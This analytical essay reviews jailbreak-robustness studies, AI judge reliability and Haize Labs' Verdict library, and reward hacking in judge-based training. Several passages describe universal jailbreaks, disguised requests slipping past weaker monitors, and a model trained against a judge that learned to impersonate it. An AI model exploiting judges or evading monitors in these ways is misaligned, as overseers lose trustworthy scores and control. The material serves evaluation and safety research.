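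An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If the comparison covers 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.67, which is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The competition also included many prompt injections, which succeeded far more often than attacks typed by the user. The figure is good evidence that capability does not reliably bring robustness, but only indirect evidence about the jailbreaks that Haize Labs studied.

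The Institute instead attributes most of the progress to the effort that companies put into defences. Its experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests about biological misuse on one model, but more than seven hours on a model released six months later. This comparison alone can't show whether better defences or greater capability made the difference. Davies gave a more informative comparison of a single model, which took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. The model's general capability was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from something specific to the subject, most plausibly the developer's extra protection. Biology may also be easier to defend, as the Institute notes that a developer can be stricter about types of request that have few harmless uses.

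Hours of expert time are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged, but they show partial progress that a count of broken models does not. The Institute had still broken every system it tested. It also gave a reason, in line with Huang and colleagues' argument, why greater capability can sometimes make a model easier to break. If a model can interpret a disguised request but the weaker model monitoring it can't, the monitor will let the request through.

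FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison showed even larger differences between developers. Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an expert against each developer's leading model. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random set included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's set included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

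FAR.AI also estimated that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For the two stronger models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost above $14,000, if such a jailbreak exists. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

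AI judges scored the answers and agreed with people on 89% of the 600 examples that FAR.AI checked. In that sample, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be above the reported number than below it.

The four models differ in both capability and defences, so the ranking doesn't show which matters more. Comparing two versions of Grok is more useful. The expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had similar or larger numbers in the other four areas. If the newer model were more robust in general, the numbers would probably have fallen more evenly. This fits the Institute's view that developers improve the areas they work on.

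Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had long doubted that developers could build effective defences. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the results for OpenAI and Anthropic helped make him relatively optimistic that careful deployment could contain the worst misuse. But FAR.AI's ranking left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. Haize Labs' directed searches are attacks of this kind, so the ranking does not yet show how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol perform on the sort of test Tang recommends.

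## Verdict and the reliability of AI judges

Tang argued on The Cognitive Revolution in September 2024 that an automated search for failures is only as good as the scores that guide it. He was explaining why people had to check some of the o1 results. Red-teamers had paid a lot of attention to attacks, he said, but the work "really comes down to how well can you eval" the responses. The usual shortcut is to ask an off-the-shelf language model to rate a response's harmfulness from 1 to 10. Tang called these ratings "pretty horribly calibrated", with many false positives and false negatives.

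A judge is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 80 of every 100 responses it rates 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. Tang cared most about errors near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, because models already tell the extreme cases apart fairly well. A reply that leaks a little personal data may do more damage than a flagrantly harmful one, since a filter will probably catch the flagrant one.

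In his 2025 talk, Tang added that an AI judge may invent reasons for its verdict, or change the verdict when someone rewords the instructions. He also said it may favour the first of two answers, so swapping them can change the winner. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) also lists biases towards a certain style or tone and towards the output of particular models. An AI judge is a language model, so it has the same brittleness it is supposed to detect in other systems.

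### How Verdict builds a judge

Verdict is an open-source library that Tang and his colleague Nimit Kalra presented in February 2025. It replaces a single call to a judge with a series of smaller steps. Tang describes this as scaling judge-time compute, the computation spent on evaluating an output rather than producing it. Many of the steps come from research on scalable oversight, which studies how weaker models or people can supervise stronger models.

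Verdict's basic building block is a unit, which usually makes one call to a language model. The developer writes the unit's prompt, chooses the model and sets a scale of permitted answers, such as 1 to 5 or "safe" and "unsafe". They also specify what information the unit accepts, what the model may generate and what the unit passes on. Verdict checks that each unit's output fits the next unit's input, so a unit that takes a number never receives a paragraph. This prevents a common formatting problem with AI judges, but a correctly formatted score can still be wrong.

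Units sit in layers, and a chain of layers forms a pipeline. Suppose an airline wants to check whether its chatbot described a refund policy correctly. One unit could list every condition the chatbot stated. The next could compare the list with the policy and give a score, and a third could look for mistakes in that comparison. The airline could run this sequence three times and take the median score. Other pipelines make models argue for opposing verdicts before a judge decides, or poll a panel of different models.

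Verdict can also get more information from a single score. Suppose a judge rates a reply from 1 to 5, and the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. A plain judge that reports the most likely score gives 4. Verdict can instead report the weighted average, 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If the probabilities for another reply are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the plain judge again gives 4, but the weighted average is 3.7. This is useful in haizing, where the software has to determine which of two mediocre replies is closer to a failure. But it helps only if the probabilities are informative, and an overconfident model will put nearly all the weight on one score.

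Combining several judgments has a similar limit. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But three copies of one model share its biases, so if the model rates long answers too highly, the majority vote will too. A critic or a debate may do better because it can bring up a fact that was missing from the first judgment.

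### Three tests of Verdict

Kalra and Tang tested three different Verdict pipelines against single models:

| Test | Verdict | GPT-4o alone | OpenAI reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 96.44% | 96.00% | 96.00% (o1) |
| JudgeBench | 63.55% | 56.57% | 75.43% (o1-preview) |
| ExpertQA | 79.17% | 64.67% | 69.91% (o1) |

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The pipeline reasoned about each case, judged it twice and averaged the results. Kalra and Tang call the result state of the art, but its lead over GPT-4o and o1 is only two prompts out of 450, which could easily be chance.

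JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct response from a pair, on questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Verdict used four units to argue for and against the two responses and a fifth to choose between them. All five ran on GPT-4o, so the seven-point gain over GPT-4o alone is better evidence that structure helps. But o1-preview, with no added structure, scored almost 12 points higher than Verdict. Kalra and Tang write that Verdict came second only to the o1 models, but their table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly ahead, at 64.29%.

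It's also doubtful whether the JudgeBench scores are comparable. Every other score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 350, but Verdict's 63.55% does not. JudgeBench normally shows each pair of answers in both orders and counts contradictory judgments as errors, which can push a weak judge well below the 50% that random guessing would score if each pair were shown once. Kalra and Tang don't say whether Verdict was scored this way.

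The largest gain is on ExpertQA, a test with questions from specialists in fields such as medicine and law. The judge has to detect answers that experts considered untrue. Three copies of a GPT-4o judge each explained a verdict, another unit checked each explanation, and the pipeline took the highest of the three scores. Its lead of 14.5 points on a dataset built from 2,177 questions is too large to be chance.

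The result may still be partly an artefact of measurement. Kalra and Tang copied the other models' scores from a public leaderboard, which reports balanced accuracy, a measure that gives true and untrue answers equal weight. They call their own measure simply "accuracy". If experts had approved 80% of the answers, a judge that approved everything would score 80% on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy. If Verdict's score is plain accuracy, the comparison means little.

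In his talk, Tang said that a Verdict judge built on the small GPT-4o mini had beaten o1 on this task at less than a third of the cost. But in the paper, that version scored 67.72%, about two points below o1, and only the GPT-4o version beat o1. The conference pointed out the mismatch in its written account of the talk.

The tests make it plausible that added structure improves a given model's judgment on hard questions, but they don't show which steps help. Kalra and Tang did not compare Verdict with the obvious cheap alternative of asking GPT-4o the same question several times and taking a vote. They also used a different pipeline for each test and did not report how many pipelines they tried first. If they chose the best of several after seeing the test scores, the gains are inflated.

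There is less evidence from practice. RAND, an American research institute, thanks Kalra and Tang in a report on automated grading for helping it run graders at scale with Verdict. This suggests that the library is usable, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. Tang also said that a voice-agent company's evaluations agreed with human ground truth 38% more often with Verdict. His baseline was the company's internal staff, but the baseline in a Haize Labs case study is a single GPT-4o judge. It is unclear from either account whether the 38% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

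### Trained judges and accuracy in 2026

Tang also uses more computation on judging by training models for it. In 2025 Haize Labs trained two small judges with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The judges learned to write criteria for each case before criticising the response. The larger one, j1-micro, has 1.7 billion parameters and scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o mini, both much larger, scored 80.1%. Tang told his audience that the smaller judge had similar numbers, but the company's code repository lists its score as 62.35%, where guessing would get about 50%.

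*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) extended this work to responses that contain images. Its judge, mj1, first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response and checks them against its descriptions before scoring the responses. The order matters because models tend to focus less on an image as they write more text.

The training also addressed position bias. Before Kumar and colleagues added a reward for consistency, the model chose the first response about twice as often as the second, although each was the better one equally often. To earn the new reward, the model had to prefer the same response after the two swapped places. This almost removed the imbalance. However, the check reuses the judge's earlier notes with the labels exchanged, so it can miss a bias that arose while the model was writing them. It can also miss errors that the judge makes in both orders.

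On Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 comparisons with human preference labels, mj1 agreed with the labels 77.0% of the time. Kumar and colleagues report 70–76% for leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. mj1's score is impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. But mj1, the best judge in that comparison in March 2026, still disagreed with people on nearly a quarter of the pairs, though some of those disagreements will be matters of taste.

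Judges do better when the question is clearer, but they still make serious errors. In July 2026, for example, FAR.AI's judges missed successful jailbreaks. Better models have not removed the problem Tang described in 2024.

### Fitting a judge to a company's experts

A general-purpose judge also lacks information about what a particular business wants. In theCUBE's *Physical AI & Robotics Leaders*, Tang described active alignment, his term for adjusting a judge to match a company's own experts. The process starts from a code of conduct or a few replies marked by an expert, and produces a rubric for the judge and a small update to the underlying model's parameters.

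The choice of examples matters a great deal when there are so few. Suppose a bank's expert rejects a reply that says "most people your age hold more shares". The expert may object because this sounds like investment advice, or because the claim has no source. The expert's label on a reply that gives similar advice with a good source would show which rule to write, while a label on another unsourced piece of advice would not.

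Tang's claim to theCUBE that "nobody else is working on this problem" is not true now, and may not have been when he made it. Databricks' *Align judges with humans*, a guide to the company's software, describes a very similar process in which experts correct a judge's assessments and an optimiser revises the judge. Databricks says that this improves agreement with people by 30 to 50 percent, but this vendor's figure is as hard to interpret as Tang's 38%. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a Chrome for Developers guide, supports Tang's preference for a few expert labels, and rates 30 good ones far above 300 from non-experts.

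Thirty labels may be enough to fit a judge but are too few to verify its accuracy. If a judge agrees with an expert on 27 of 30 new examples, the observed agreement rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 98%. A company that needs to know whether its judge misses one bad reply in 20 or one in five will need many more labels, especially of bad replies. If two experts disagree, a judge fitted to one will reproduce that expert's opinion.

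This complicates Tang's prediction of a "SOC 2 for AI". He imagined testing a system against "whatever that compliance rule set is", or against rules about quality. A judge fitted to one bank's experts measures whether a chatbot meets that bank's standard, which may be lower than a competitor's. An auditor could still let each company write its own rules if every company had to validate its judges the same way, for example on unseen cases labelled by outside experts. The prediction is plausible, but agreeing on that validation would be hard, and Tang did not explain how it would work.

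### From judge to reward model

Tang described these fitted judges to theCUBE as "hyper-specific reward models". A reward model's scores are used to train another model, and Kalra and Tang had already proposed using Verdict in this way for tasks without a checkable answer. AI Engineer describes the aim as turning expert judgment into feedback that models can learn from. Judging for training is much harder than judging for testing, because a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly, which researchers call reward hacking.

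Haize Labs' method for such tasks is TournO. According to AI Engineer, it makes a model's candidate responses compete in small tournaments, combines the outcomes with individual scores, and adjusts the balance between the two to reduce overfitting. The account includes no results, so the best evidence on the idea comes from other groups.

The case for tournaments is that separate scores often fail to distinguish good answers. A common training method generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a judge gives eight answers 4 out of 5 each, the model learns nothing, but comparing them directly might still identify the best one. *ArenaRL*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, uses tournaments for this reason. *Tournament Style RL*, from the same conference, instead compares each answer with a fixed set of ranked reference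 answers.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a small model that searches the web and writes research reports. The model wrote eight reports for each question, and a judge picked winners from shuffled groups over repeated tournaments. After two passes through the training data, the model trained with the best tournament setting scored 55.09 on a benchmark of research tasks, compared with 50.71 for the best method of separate scoring. With one simple form of separate scoring, the model's result rose from 32.13 to 38.60 after the first pass and then fell back to 32.14, which suggests that longer training against those scores made it worse.

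The advantage of tournaments is less secure than the headline figure suggests. Four of the ten tournament settings that Yang and colleagues tried did worse than the best separate scoring, and the average of all ten, about 51.8, is only one point above it. The same AI model also served as the judge in training and in the main evaluation, so part of the gain could come from learning that judge's preferences. Yang and colleagues report that the method remained effective with other judges, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design, in which a model trains against one judge and a panel of three judges from different model families evaluates it.

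In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind could measure reward hacking directly because they used mathematics problems with known answers. They trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge that could not see those answers. With separate scoring, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

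The model exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored them separately, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. This is probably because a comparison produces a winner even when both solutions are wrong, and the more persuasive one then wins. The problem would be less visible in Yang and colleagues' research reports, which have no single right answer. TournO's mixture of comparisons and individual scores is sensible because the judge can give both answers low scores, though this won't help if the judge is wrong about both.

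Debate worked better. Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but accuracy stayed high as training continued. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Another round of rebuttal helped when the team weakened the judge, but not with the stronger judge. So extra structure seems most useful when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

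Verdict also includes debate, but these results don't carry over to it directly. Verdict's debaters are off-the-shelf models that do not change as the model they judge learns. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using critics of this kind worked no better than using none, so they had to train the critic alongside the solver. Even then they had to limit the length of its critiques, because otherwise it won almost every time by overwhelming the judge with text. A Verdict debate that works well for testing a model could therefore still fail as a reward for training it.
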